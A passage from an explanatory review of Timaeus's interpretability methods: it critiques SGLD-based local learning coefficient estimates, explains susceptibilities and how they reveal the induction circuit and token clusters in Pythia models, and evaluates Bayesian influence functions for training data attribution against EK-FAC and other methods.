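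Measuring components one at a time can also miss what they do together. At step 32,000, removing all eight first-layer heads at once reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while removing each head alone gave reductions that summed to only 0.08. When one head is removed, the others can compensate. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not with changes in their joint effect (0.03). This supports the worry that refined LLCs will miss behaviour spread over many components. Measuring pairs of components detected some interactions, but the correlations were only about 0.15.

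### How far the sampler moves the weights

None of these comparisons used SGLD to measure the local geometry, because Ji and colleagues found that it does not stay near the trained network. They had first run it on every component at every checkpoint, with settings that gave the data little weight and only a weak pull back to the trained weights. In a sample of these runs, the weights had typically moved by almost five times their own size. For the full model, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 expected from guessing at random among all 50,304 tokens.

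The noise causes most of this. For an attention head, each step adds noise with a variance of 0.000025 to every weight. Over 160 steps, this builds up to a typical displacement of √(160 × 0.000025), or about 0.06, which is more than twice the size of a typical weight. The gradient has very little influence against noise this large, though leaving the gradient out made the final loss somewhat worse.

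The researchers then tried the standard settings of Timaeus's own software, which make the data and the pull count for much more. The weights still moved by about three times their size at the smaller of two step sizes, and none of the 48 runs ended in the region where predictions stay the same. The stronger gradient also kept training the model on the small set of bracket strings, so the loss fell below its starting value. This made the LLC estimates negative in at least 21 of 24 cases, although a true LLC can't be negative.

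Strengthening the pull toward the trained weights doesn't fix the method. To keep the weights within 5% of their typical size, the localisation strength γ must be about 700,000, compared with 100 in the standard settings. At that strength the loss hardly affects the sampler's path, and the draws come from the prior, a bell curve around the trained weights. Their average loss still shows how much random noise worsens the model's performance, but that is the Fisher trace again, which researchers can compute without SGLD.

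A sampler that adds random noise to millions of weights will give a stable average even if that average doesn't describe the neighbourhood the theory is about. This is a serious problem for estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) in large models.

It also suggests how an LLC curve could mislead. Suppose that sampling damages the model so badly at every checkpoint that its loss always ends up near 10. As training reduces the real loss from 8 to 2, the difference between the two losses rises from 2 to 8, and the estimated LLC rises with it. The LLC curve is then just the loss curve upside down. In the first sweep of Pythia-1B, the estimates for the full model fit this pattern almost exactly, with a correlation of about 0.99 between the estimate and the negative of the loss. After step 2,000 the match was much weaker, so the estimates from then on did reflect something besides the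 loss.

This can't explain all the small-model results, because the regression network's LLC fell while its loss was still improving. It is less clear whether those estimates were local. With the localisation strength of 100 that Hoogland and colleagues report for their language model, each weight could move about 0.1 from its trained value. Whether that is far depends on the size of that model's weights, and Ji and colleagues measured displacement only in Pythia-1B.

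The compression study used the same family of models as the bracket test, so the doubt applies to it more directly. Its practical result could still hold, because compression also moves weights by a finite amount. An estimate that measures damage from large disturbances may therefore predict compressibility well even if it doesn't measure the LLC.

The estimates from the ruined Pythia models still had some use. Over training, they correlated (0.46) with how accurately a linear probe could read, from the model's internal activity, the distance back to the bracket that had to be closed next. None of the local measures tracked the probe's accuracy. But the correlation disappeared for changes between neighbouring checkpoints (0.02), so the estimates tracked the long-term development of this ability and not its timing.

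Ji and colleagues studied one model on one artificial task, and they list both as limitations. An obvious next step is to repeat their measurements on the two-layer models, where Wang and colleagues already know what each head does. If the heads still fell into the same groups when the weights were restricted to values that preserve the model's predictions, the small-model results would be much better supported.

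## Reading internal structure from responses to data

Heads that do quite different jobs can have the same refined LLC. Timaeus now relies more on susceptibilities to infer a network's structure. These measure how each part of the network would respond if the training data changed slightly. The fifth of the plan's seven claims depends on how much researchers can learn from these responses.

### From a shift in the data to a covariance

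Suppose we replace a small fraction h of the training text with computer code. If L is the loss on the original text and L′ the loss on code, the loss on the mixture is (1 − h)·L + h·L′. As h grows, the mixture loss changes at the rate ΔL = L′ − L, which depends on the parameters w.

The posterior shifts too, and with it the average of any observable φ, meaning any function of the parameters. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, prove a formula for the size of that change. The argument is short:

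1. Before the shift, the posterior weight of w is proportional to exp(−nβL(w)) times the prior.
2. The shift multiplies this weight by exp(−nβh·ΔL(w)), which for small h is about 1 − nβh·ΔL(w).
3. The weights must again sum to one, so we divide them all by their new total, about 1 − nβh·⟨ΔL⟩. The angle brackets stand for an average over the original posterior.
4. The average of φ therefore changes by about −nβh·(⟨φ·ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩·⟨ΔL⟩).

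The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL, which is positive if the two tend to be high at the same settings. Dividing the change by nβh gives the susceptibility:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The right-hand side depends only on the original posterior, so researchers don't have to retrain the network on the new mixture. They can use one set of samples to calculate the response to many different shifts. Physicists call this kind of relation the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. They use it, for example, to predict how a material will respond to a weak magnetic field by measuring how its magnetisation fluctuates when no field is applied.

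We can check the formula on a posterior with only two settings, A and B, each with half the weight. Suppose φ is 0 at A and 1 at B, so its average is 0.5. If ΔL is 0.3 at A and 0.1 at B, the covariance is 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.05, and χ is +0.05. With nβ = 30, a 1% shift should raise the average of φ by 30 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.015, and an exact calculation gives the same answer. The formula fails for large shifts. If we replaced all the text, it would predict a rise of 1.5, but φ can't exceed 1, and the true rise is just under 0.5.

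*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) explains that the choice of φ determines what the covariance describes. If φ is the loss on another example, the covariance is the Bayesian influence function, which measures how one example affects another. To study internal structure, researchers choose a φ that belongs to one component of the network.

### One attention head and one token

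To study an attention head, Baker and colleagues vary only that head's weights and let φ be the increase in average loss over its value at the trained weights w*. Multiplying the posterior average of φ by nβ gives an estimate of the head's refined LLC, so a susceptibility is roughly the rate at which the head's LLC changes as the data shift.

The smallest possible shift gives slightly more weight to a single next token in a single context. If ℓ(w) is the loss on that token, the per-token susceptibility of the head is

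χ = −Cov(L(w) − L(w*), ℓ(w) − L(w))

In the "Marie Curie" example, suppose the sampler visits four settings of an induction head. The first is the trained setting, and the others are progressively worse.

| Setting | Rise in average loss | Loss on "Curie" after the second "Marie" | Loss on "said" in the same place | Loss on "the" elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
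| 3 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| **Susceptibility** | | −0.0375 | +0.0375 | +0.0125 |

Damage to the head makes "Curie" less likely and "said" more likely. Baker and colleagues would say that the head expresses "Curie", which has a negative susceptibility, and suppresses "said", which has a positive one. The head has no effect on "the", yet its susceptibility is also positive, because the loss on "the" stays the same while the average loss rises. The sign therefore depends on how the loss on a token changes relative to the average, and a small positive value may only mean that the head has little effect on the token. Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between these signs and the direct effect of each head's output on the scores of tokens, which other researchers use to identify suppression.

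The per-token values add up as expected. The researchers mixed 10% of another dataset into the training text, so the average per-token susceptibility on that dataset should be ten times the response to the mixture. Across all heads and datasets, the best-fitting line relating the two had a slope of 9.79. This result supports the arithmetic and the sampling, but it doesn't show what the values mean.

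The same token can have quite different susceptibilities in different contexts. In scientific papers, one first-layer head had mostly positive values for "to" as an ordinary English word and mostly negative ones for "to" inside a typesetting command. Researchers can also use the per-token values to explain a head's response to a whole dataset. One previous-token head had an unusually negative response to code, and over a quarter of the difference between its response and another head's came from its stronger response to spaces, which are common in code.

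### The response matrix and the induction circuit

To look for structure, Baker and colleagues put the susceptibilities into a response matrix, with a row for each token in its context and a column for each head. They then apply principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the pattern accounting for most of the variation in a table, then the pattern accounting for most of what remains, and so on. Here is a small made-up matrix:

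| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Token 2 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −6.0 |
| Token 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Token 4 | −5.5 | −5.5 | −4.0 |

The three heads mostly rise and fall together, and this shared pattern, the first component, accounts for 98% of the variation. The second component, which accounts for the other 2%, contrasts A and B with C, with positive loadings (weights) on A and B and a negative loading on C. A and B are higher than C on tokens 1 and 2 and lower on tokens 3 and 4, which suggests that A and B do something together that C does not.

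The real matrix has much the same form. Baker and colleagues used the two-layer, 3-million-parameter language model from the LLC experiments, because earlier work had identified what its heads do. They took 20,000 tokens from each dataset and analysed the two layers separately.

| Component | Share of variation, first layer | Share of variation, second layer | Proposed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
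| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Where words begin and end |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets |

The first component is nearly the same for every head. It separates word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets from word beginnings and spaces, so the researchers connect it with learning to divide text into words. Part of this component may come from how they estimate the covariance. They average ℓ − L over samples in which every weight in the network varies, but calculate the other averages from samples in which only one head's weights vary. This average of ℓ − L is therefore the same for all heads, and it adds a multiple of one pattern to every column.

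The second component is the main result. All five heads of the induction circuit load positively on it, and the other eleven heads load negatively. In the data, the component separates repeated sequences from word endings. Baker and colleagues conclude that the circuit expresses repeated sequences while the other heads suppress them.

Chance is a poor explanation for this component, although one with such a small share of the variation could easily be noise. If the signs were random, apart from not all being the same, a component would reproduce a given split of eight heads about once in 127 tries. This component reproduces the correct split in both layers. Baker and colleagues also report that the second component picks out the induction circuit in three more models they trained from other random starting points.

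However, the researchers already knew about induction heads. Someone who didn't would have had to guess that a component that explained 0.39% of the variation was worth studying. The third component, for example, is hard to interpret. It has positive loadings on five heads. Earlier ablation experiments had linked three of them to closing brackets, but the role of the other two is less clear.

### How the layout forms during training

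In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model through training. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, so it is a point in 16-dimensional space. At four checkpoints, they plotted these points on a plane with UMAP, a program that tries to keep near neighbours close together, and coloured each point by token type, such as word ending, number or bracket.

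The resulting picture is long and thin because most of the variation lies along the first component. At step 900, the end of the first developmental stage, that component accounts for 98.81% of the variation, and the colours are mostly mixed together. By the end of training its share has fallen to 95.19%, so the share left for differences between heads has grown about fourfold, from 1.19% to 4.81%, and the colours form distinct stripes. Most of this separation happens between steps 900 and 9,000.

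As the induction circuit forms, the tokens that complete repeated sequences separate from the rest, and the main body of the picture thickens on one side. A group of spaces and line breaks also separates from the main body, forming what Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin". They associate this previously unnoticed structure with counting spaces. It arises partly because the model's small vocabulary often makes a space its own token. The overall picture looked much the same in models trained from three other random starting points.

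The picture shows which tokens get similar responses from the heads. To establish that certain heads count spaces, researchers would have to intervene on those heads and check whether the predictions after a run of spaces go wrong. UMAP also doesn't preserve the distances between faraway groups, and it can make sparse regions look as dense as crowded ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these distortions and rely only on large features that depend on which points are neighbours in the original space.

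### Clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for groups of tokens in the full set of susceptibilities and use such pictures only as illustrations. They measured how 32 components of Pythia-14M, a public model with 14 million parameters, responded to 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 datasets.

The researchers have a theoretical reason to expect groups. Their argument uses a table with a column for every context and a row for every possible next token, giving the true probability of each continuation. Singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, breaks the table into a sum of simpler patterns, which they call modes. In their toy example, a full stop is always followed by a capitalised word in one context, always by a new line in another, and by either in a third. The table has two modes, an average of the two continuations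 and a contrast between them. The ambiguous context has no weight in the contrast.

A per-token susceptibility is a weighted sum of the network's responses to these modes. The coefficients depend only on the data, so two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons get similar susceptibilities. So do tokens that differ only in a mode to which the network doesn't respond. The argument is sound but quite general, because it works for any covariance with a token's loss, whatever distribution the network's weights are drawn from. Nobody can calculate the modes of real text, so the link between a particular cluster of tokens and a particular mode is a hypothesis.

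To find the clusters, Gordon and colleagues first subtract each token's average response across the components, which removes the shared pattern. They then link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. Starting from a randomly chosen token, they rank the others by how often a short random walk along the links reaches them. They cut the ranking where the resulting group has the lowest conductance, which is the share of its total link weight that leads outside the group. They discard groups of fewer than 20 tokens and groups that contain nearly everything the walk reached, then start again from a token they have not yet visited.

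This produced 510 clusters, which contain about 64% of the tokens. Some clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks that mean multiplication are in different clusters from those that mark italics, and opening quotation marks are in different clusters from closing ones. Other clusters group different tokens, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject, or the letters used as variables after a multiplication sign. There are also sequences of clusters for the successive parts of an HTML tag, from the opening bracket to the closing one.

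These examples suggest that the responses depend on a token's function as well as its identity. But the functions are simple, mostly in grammar, punctuation, mathematical notation and code. Gordon and colleagues say that even their most abstract clusters are "still quite low-level". Many clusters are also each specific to one narrow source. One covers commas in lists of Enron email addresses, and dozens cover the wording of computer-generated maths problems, which made up a thirteenth of the sample.

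### How the researchers judged the clusters

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a label for each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the labels by hand, though one of the 510 entries in their list still reads "No description available". They also tested whether the tokens in a cluster shared a theme. The main text describes this as a check of 30 randomly selected clusters, but the appendix shows 30 samples from each of twelve clusters. The researchers chose only some of the twelve at random and picked others as examples of a particular kind of pattern.

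In seven of the twelve clusters, more than 90% of the samples fitted the theme, and only one cluster scored below 75%. The scores leave out unclear cases, so a cluster of dashes in which 25 samples fitted, two did not and three were unclear scored 93%. These are good results, but they cover only 2.4% of the clusters. A theme is also easy to find when every token in a cluster is the same dash. Clusters that separate two uses of one token are more convincing, because sorting tokens by spelling could not have produced them.

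As a second test, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. They had no autoencoders for Pythia-14M, so they used existing ones for the middle layers of Pythia-70M, a larger model in the same family. They took up to 30 tokens from each cluster, along with about 60 tokens of text surrounding each one. A feature counted as active on a token if its activation there was at least 0.1 and at or above the 90th percentile for the passage. They counted a match if one of the strongest features was active on at least 80% of the cluster's tokens.

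By this rule, 259 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Almost all of the matched features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters. For example, one feature was active on 90% of the tokens in a cluster of "True" and "False" answers to maths problems, and on 0.2% of tokens from other clusters.

The 50.8% match rate is weaker evidence than it sounds. Three layers with 32,768 features each provide nearly 100,000 candidates for every cluster, and several clusters can share one match. The same feature matches "Let" at the start of a maths problem, the variable v after "Let", a typesetting command, part of a path in Enron email addresses and the letter D in the names of some functions in code. It is hard to see what pattern these five share. Gordon and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into the match rate, because several features are usually active on a token while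 each token belongs to only one cluster. It would help to know how often the same rule finds a match for arbitrary groups of identically spelled tokens.

The clusters without a match might reflect structure that autoencoders miss, noise, or the fact that the comparison used two different models. The comparison has not yet shown a case where susceptibilities revealed something important that an autoencoder missed. The advantage of susceptibilities is that each response belongs to a known head, whereas an autoencoder feature comes from the combined activity of everything up to its layer.

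### Comparison with ablation and random noise

Baker and colleagues also compared susceptibilities with ablation, in which researchers set a head's output to zero and record how the loss on each token changes. They found almost no correlation between the two measures for two heads and two datasets, and they take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain information that ablation does not. Susceptibilities would also be uncorrelated with ablation if they were pure noise, but then they could not have picked out the induction circuit.

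Ablation removes a head completely, while a susceptibility averages over many partial changes to the head's weights. In one legal text, repeated sequences stood out clearly in a head's susceptibilities but not in the effects of ablating it. Ablation is the better way to find out what a network does without a head, because it tests this directly. Susceptibilities seem more useful earlier, when researchers don't yet know which heads to group together or which tokens to test them on.

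A method that needs less compute might yield the same groups. According to Timaeus's theory, the geometry of the loss matters, so sampling from the posterior should reveal more than adding random noise to the weights. Gordon and colleagues tested this by setting nβ to zero, which removes the data's influence on the sampler.

| | Posterior samples | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
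| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Variation in the first component | 71% | 87% |

With noise alone, opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters, and the components responded more alike, so the loss contributes something. But noise alone still produced more than half as many clusters as when the loss was included, and Gordon and colleagues say there is no clear measure of a cluster's quality.

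This comparison also can't show whether the sampler stayed near the trained network. Baker and colleagues call sampling quality their main limitation, and say that researchers don't understand well how the sampler's settings affect the results. Their localisation strength of 300 lets each weight move by about 0.06, which was too far in Pythia-1B. Even so, the second component's agreement with the known circuit is good evidence that the samples contain useful information.

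### Larger models

In five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the same procedure found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. Most were coherent, but most also repeated patterns from Pythia-14M. Larger models presumably respond to more patterns, so the method is probably missing many of them. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder with more parameters, distances become noisier with more components, and more modes may blur the groups together.

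They also measured the conductance of the 510 original clusters using the larger models' responses. It was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens, so the clusters aren't specific to the smallest model. Random sets are a weak baseline, though, because tokens with the same spelling would probably stay close together under almost any measure.

Baker and colleagues paid about $5,000 to measure all 384 heads of the 1.4-billion-parameter model at a single checkpoint, which is manageable at this size. Scaling up is difficult mainly because the sampler has to run separately for every component, although they have preliminary evidence that measuring a fraction of the heads may be enough.

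## Tracing behaviour to training examples with Bayesian influence functions

Susceptibilities show how the parts of a network respond to a shift in the data. Developers may also want to know which training examples are responsible for a behaviour, such as a chatbot starting to flatter its users. Researchers call this problem training data attribution, and they usually approach it by asking how the model's behaviour would change if one example had slightly more weight in training.

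Timaeus considers tools for tracing behaviour to training examples necessary for safety. As long as developers align models mainly through their training data, they will need to know how each piece of data affects the model. When Timaeus introduced its own tool, the Bayesian influence function (BIF), in 2025, it planned to test the tool's accuracy and compute requirements further before applying it to safety problems.

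### The classical influence function

Give every training example a weight of 1, and let w* be the parameters that minimise the weighted sum of the losses. If we raise the weight of example i by a small amount ε, the minimum moves. The example pushes the parameters in the direction that reduces its own loss ℓᵢ fastest, which is −∇ℓᵢ, and the curvature of the total loss resists. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes that curvature. The minimum moves by −ε·H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, so any quantity φ that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on a test question, changes at the rate

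IF(i, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

In a singular model, H may have no inverse. When the toy model's two inputs are always equal, its loss is (u + v)², and every entry of H is 2. Suppose training ends at u = v = 0, and we add an example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a correct answer of 1, so that its loss is (u − 1)². For any positive weight on this example, the new minimum is at u = 1, v = −1, where both losses are zero. The minimum jumps there as soon as the weight rises above zero, so it has no rate of change at that point.

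The usual remedy is damping, which makes H invertible by adding a small number γ to each diagonal entry. This has the same effect as a spring that pulls the parameters back to w*. But along a flat direction, the prediction then depends almost entirely on γ. In the toy model, the predicted rate of change of u is 1/(4 + γ) + 1/γ, which is about 10 for γ = 0.1 and about 100 for γ = 0.01.

The other obstacle is the Hessian's size. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody computes it. The leading approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with a product of two much smaller matrices. It covers only linear and convolutional layers, and the errors from its simplifications don't go away with more data.

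### From a minimum to a distribution

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the value of φ at the minimum with its average over the posterior. By the covariance identity behind susceptibilities, raising the weight of example i changes this average at the rate

BIF(i, φ) = −Cov(ℓᵢ(w), φ(w))

Computing a covariance doesn't require inverting the Hessian, so the covariance exists even where the loss is flat. It also exists at checkpoints that are not minima. Kreer and colleagues use the same localised posterior as for the LLC, with a quadratic penalty of strength γ that keeps samples near the checkpoint.

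Kreer and colleagues show that, when a quadratic approximation to the loss is good, the leading term of the local BIF is the damped classical formula, with γ as the damping. In the toy model, the BIF for φ = u is again 1/(4 + γ) + 1/γ. The BIF therefore avoids inverting a matrix but still depends on γ. They acknowledge that γ and the inverse temperature β are part of the definition of what they measure, and that they have no rigorous way to choose either value.

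The BIF also contains higher-order terms that the classical formula leaves out. Suppose two examples both have the loss w² and training has reached w = 0. Both gradients are zero, so the classical influence is zero. The BIF is negative because any change in w raises both losses. But retraining with more weight on either example would leave w at 0 and change neither loss, so the classical formula predicts the effect of retraining better in this case. Higher-order terms may help in other cases, but researchers have to test this by experiment.

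### Computing the BIF

The procedure reuses the SGLD sampler:

1. Start at the trained network and take a noisy step, as in estimating the LLC.
2. Run the network on every training example and every query of interest, and record each loss.
3. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps, usually over several separate runs.
4. For each pair of a training example and a query, calculate the covariance of their recorded losses and reverse the sign.

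Suppose that in three draws the loss on a training example is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and the loss on a query is 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The sample covariance is 0.02, so the BIF is −0.02. A negative BIF means that the example helps, and with β = 1 an extra copy of it should lower the query's loss by about 0.02. Kreer and colleagues often use the correlation instead of the covariance, because a few examples whose losses vary a lot could otherwise dominate the results.

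A language model produces a separate loss for each token, so one set of samples gives the influence of every token on every other. In Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the most strongly linked pairs included "She" and the French "elle", and "3" and "three". Influence scores for whole passages were harder to interpret. Neither the BIF nor EK-FAC picked out obviously relevant passages from 400 training sequences for a query in which an AI assistant describes its objective function, and high BIF scores often came from common tokens such as full stops.

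### Retraining tests

The direct test of an influence score is to retrain the model without the example, but doing this for every example takes too much compute, so researchers usually calculate a linear datamodeling score (LDS) instead. They retrain the model on many random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the influences of its examples to predict the loss on a query. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses across subsets, averaged over queries. Perfect predictions score 1, and random guesses score about 0.

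Kreer and colleagues retrained ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million parameters, on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They used 10,000 test images as queries. The BIF scored about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with small datasets and slightly worse with larger ones. Both did better than TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection, and GradSim, which compares the gradients of two examples without using the Hessian.

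Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment five times with different random seeds. Within each repetition, the BIF and EK-FAC agreed closely, but the scores varied a lot between repetitions. The researchers suggest that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the effects of individual examples.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, provide evidence that the score is noisy. With the same type of network and the same dataset, they found that random differences between training runs on one subset caused 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset did. With one run per subset, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.47 with the observed losses. Averaging five runs per subset would raise this to about 0.77.

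The formula that Kreer and colleagues give for their score also differs from the standard one, because it ranks queries within each subset instead of ranking subsets for each query. Suppose image A has a loss of 2.0 after training on one subset and 2.1 after training on another, while image B has losses of 0.5 and 0.4. A method that always predicts a higher loss for A than for B would get a perfect score, even if it couldn't predict which subset gives the lower loss for either image. This matters more for judging how accurate any method is than for comparing methods in the same experiment.

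In the language-model test, the BIF did clearly worse than EK-FAC and GradSim. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia passages and used each method to predict the model's loss on 256 others. The BIF scored 0.110, even after a wide search for the best sampler settings, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for GradSim, the crudest of the methods. They attribute this to poor sampling, which they expect to improve, rather than to the BIF itself. Still, the abstract's claim of state-of-the-art predictions holds only for a small image classifier, and Timaeus mainly wants to understand language models.

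### Model size and dataset size

Timaeus says the BIF scales better than EK-FAC with model size but worse with dataset size. Before researchers can score anything with EK-FAC, they have to fit its approximation to the Hessian, and the compute for part of this step grows with the cube of a layer's width. The BIF has no such step, but it runs the network on all the examples again for every draw. With 2,000 draws, 400 sequences need 800,000 evaluations, and 10 million sequences would need 20 billion.

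Kreer and colleagues compared the running times of the BIF and EK-FAC on Pythia models of increasing size, using 400 training sequences and 18 queries. On the largest models, the BIF was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC and used about the same amount of graphics memory. EK-FAC spent much of its time fitting on a million text samples. It does this only once, so its average time per query would fall with more queries. For the small image classifier, where fitting is quick, EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

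The speed comparison did not measure accuracy, because retraining the large models many times would have taken too much computation. It also used quite different settings from the accuracy test on Pythia-14M. The pull toward the trained weights, γ, was 300 in the speed test and 50,000 in the accuracy test. With the weaker pull, the samples may not have stayed near the trained network. The BIF may also need more computation when researchers choose its settings for accuracy.

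The conference slides *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026) list 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters among the method's limits. That could be enough for fine-tuning, where much safety training happens, but it is far too little for pretraining. TrackStar, a 2025 method that stores a compressed gradient for every training example, has covered 160 billion tokens, 3,200 times as many, for a model with 8 billion parameters. Its index can take up to 87 terabytes for a single dataset.

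### How influence changes during training

The classical formula gives each training example a single influence, measured at the end of training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that an example's influence depends on the model's developmental stage and can change sign.

Their argument starts from a posterior split between two solutions, with probability p on one and 1 − p on the other. The covariance of the losses on two examples is then the average covariance within each solution, plus

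p(1 − p) × (difference between the solutions in loss on example 1) × (the same difference for example 2)

If moving from one solution to the other lowers both losses by 2, this extra term is 1.0 when p is one half but only 0.04 when p is 0.99. Influence should therefore peak during a transition, most strongly for the examples whose losses differ most between the two solutions. If the move lowers one loss and raises the other, the extra term is negative, and training on one example may briefly raise the other's loss even if it normally lowers it.

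This is correct for the full posterior, but the local sampler is supposed to stay near one checkpoint, so it would include the extra term only if the two solutions were close together. The sign can change even without that term, because the covariance within one solution can differ from that within the other.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on a small linear network that learns the features of eight objects, including a dog, a sparrow and a pine. The network learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then one mammal from another. While it is learning to tell animals from plants, training on the dog helps it with the sparrow, because both are animals. Once it starts to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog makes it worse on the sparrow.

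Retraining without the dog showed much the same pattern as the BIF. Lee and colleagues had chosen the BIF settings that agreed best with retraining, so the close match partly results from that choice. They also removed the dog for 100 passes through the data at different points in training. The effect on the loss for the cat was largest at about pass 6,000, where the BIF peaked, and had the opposite sign at about pass 3,000.

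These results are good evidence that timing matters, at least in this network. They are weaker evidence for the BIF or for singular learning theory, because the damped classical formula showed similar trends when the researchers applied it at each checkpoint. Lee and colleagues also derived the pattern from the equations of gradient descent in linear networks, without using a posterior.

The researchers grouped tokens in Pythia-14M by their role in the text and averaged the influence between groups. Early in training, learning from left brackets helped the model predict right brackets, and vice versa. This influence became harmful as the model learned to tell the two apart. From about step 128, learning from tokens that complete repeated sequences increasingly helped the model predict other such tokens. This effect peaked after about 30,000 steps, around when other researchers had found the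 induction circuit to be strongest.

Lee and colleagues trained their own copy of the model and saved it every 100 steps. The influence between repeated sequences changed sharply as the induction heads formed. A standard score for induction heads, which researchers calculate from attention patterns, began to rise slightly earlier, so the BIF did not give an earlier warning for this circuit. However, the score only works if researchers already know what an induction head does.

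They then used the BIF to predict the effect of changing the data at different times. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer several times from the same starting point with the same data order, each time multiplying the loss on repeated patterns by four during a different 500-step window. In the unaltered run, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed the heads or prevented them from forming properly, while extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form as early as about step 5,000. A window starting at step 2,000 made little difference. This agreed with the BIF, which had been falling quickly in the later windows.

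It is interesting that extra weight did harm when added early, since one might expect more training on repeated patterns to help at any time. But all the runs started from the same point, and Lee and colleagues didn't compare the BIF with simpler ways to choose the window, such as tracking the loss on repeated text.

### Other attribution methods

| Method | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
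| EK-FAC | Approximates the Hessian layer by layer | Expensive fitting for wide layers; skips some layer types |
| TrackStar | Compares compressed gradients, with corrections for curvature | Very large index |
| MAGIC | Differentiates through one whole training run | Needs a training process that responds smoothly to the data |
| BIF | Correlates losses over samples of the weights | Runs over all the data at every draw; sensitive to the sampler's settings |

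MAGIC may be the strongest of these in principle. It fixes the network's starting weights and the order of the data, so the result of training depends only on how heavily each example is weighted. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that the exact influence is then a sum of contributions from every training step, with no need to approximate a Hessian. However, the calculation is valid only for some training recipes, and it describes a single run. The BIF describes an average over a distribution of networks near the trained one, so the two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

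*Under the Influence* (2026) tested whether three methods could find the pretraining examples with the properties relevant to an output. The researchers knew which examples these were because they had filtered the data themselves. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, did best on all four linguistic patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. The study did not test the BIF. The BIF's loss to GradSim on Pythia-14M doesn't show that it would rank below all three, because that experiment involved fine-tuning and a different score.

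Vary and colleagues didn't include the BIF in their tests either, so most of the evidence on its accuracy comes from the people who developed it. A fair independent comparison would use a language model, the standard LDS corrected for training noise, and the same computing budget for every method, including the time spent finding good settings.

### Predicting a reweighting and explaining a behaviour

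An influence score predicts what a small change in a training example's weight would do. Even a perfectly accurate score may not explain why the model learned a behaviour.

A covariance is symmetric, so the BIF of example i on query j is the same as the BIF of j on i. One can also calculate it for text the model has never seen, to predict the effect of adding it to the training data. The link between "She" and "elle" in Pythia-2.8B therefore shows that disturbing the weights affects both tokens similarly, but not that the model learned one from the other.

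Redundant examples are also hard to score individually. If a model learned to flatter from 1,000 similar conversations, removing any one might change almost nothing, although removing them all would remove the behaviour. Each conversation would have a low score, and the scores might not add up to the effect of removing the whole set. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) addresses this by scoring sets of examples together, according to how much less certain the model's answer becomes without them. For single examples, the method agrees with classical influence.

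The timing of an example's influence also matters. Suppose an example lowers the loss on a query by 0.3 early in training and raises it by 0.3 later. Its total influence is zero, which is the right answer for a developer deciding whether to delete it, but the example may have determined which structure formed first. Lee and colleagues raise this possibility as a limitation of methods that add up influence over training. It is the best argument for measuring influence at many checkpoints.

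In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that influence scores can be useful for choosing which training examples to rewrite, even when they poorly predict the effect of giving those examples more or less weight. They fine-tuned four open models, with one to seven billion parameters, and studied how often each model declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to choose the 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples that should matter most. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. When the researchers kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones that declined to answer, the models declined more often, and the effect was larger than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples.

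## Choosing training data to shape internal structure

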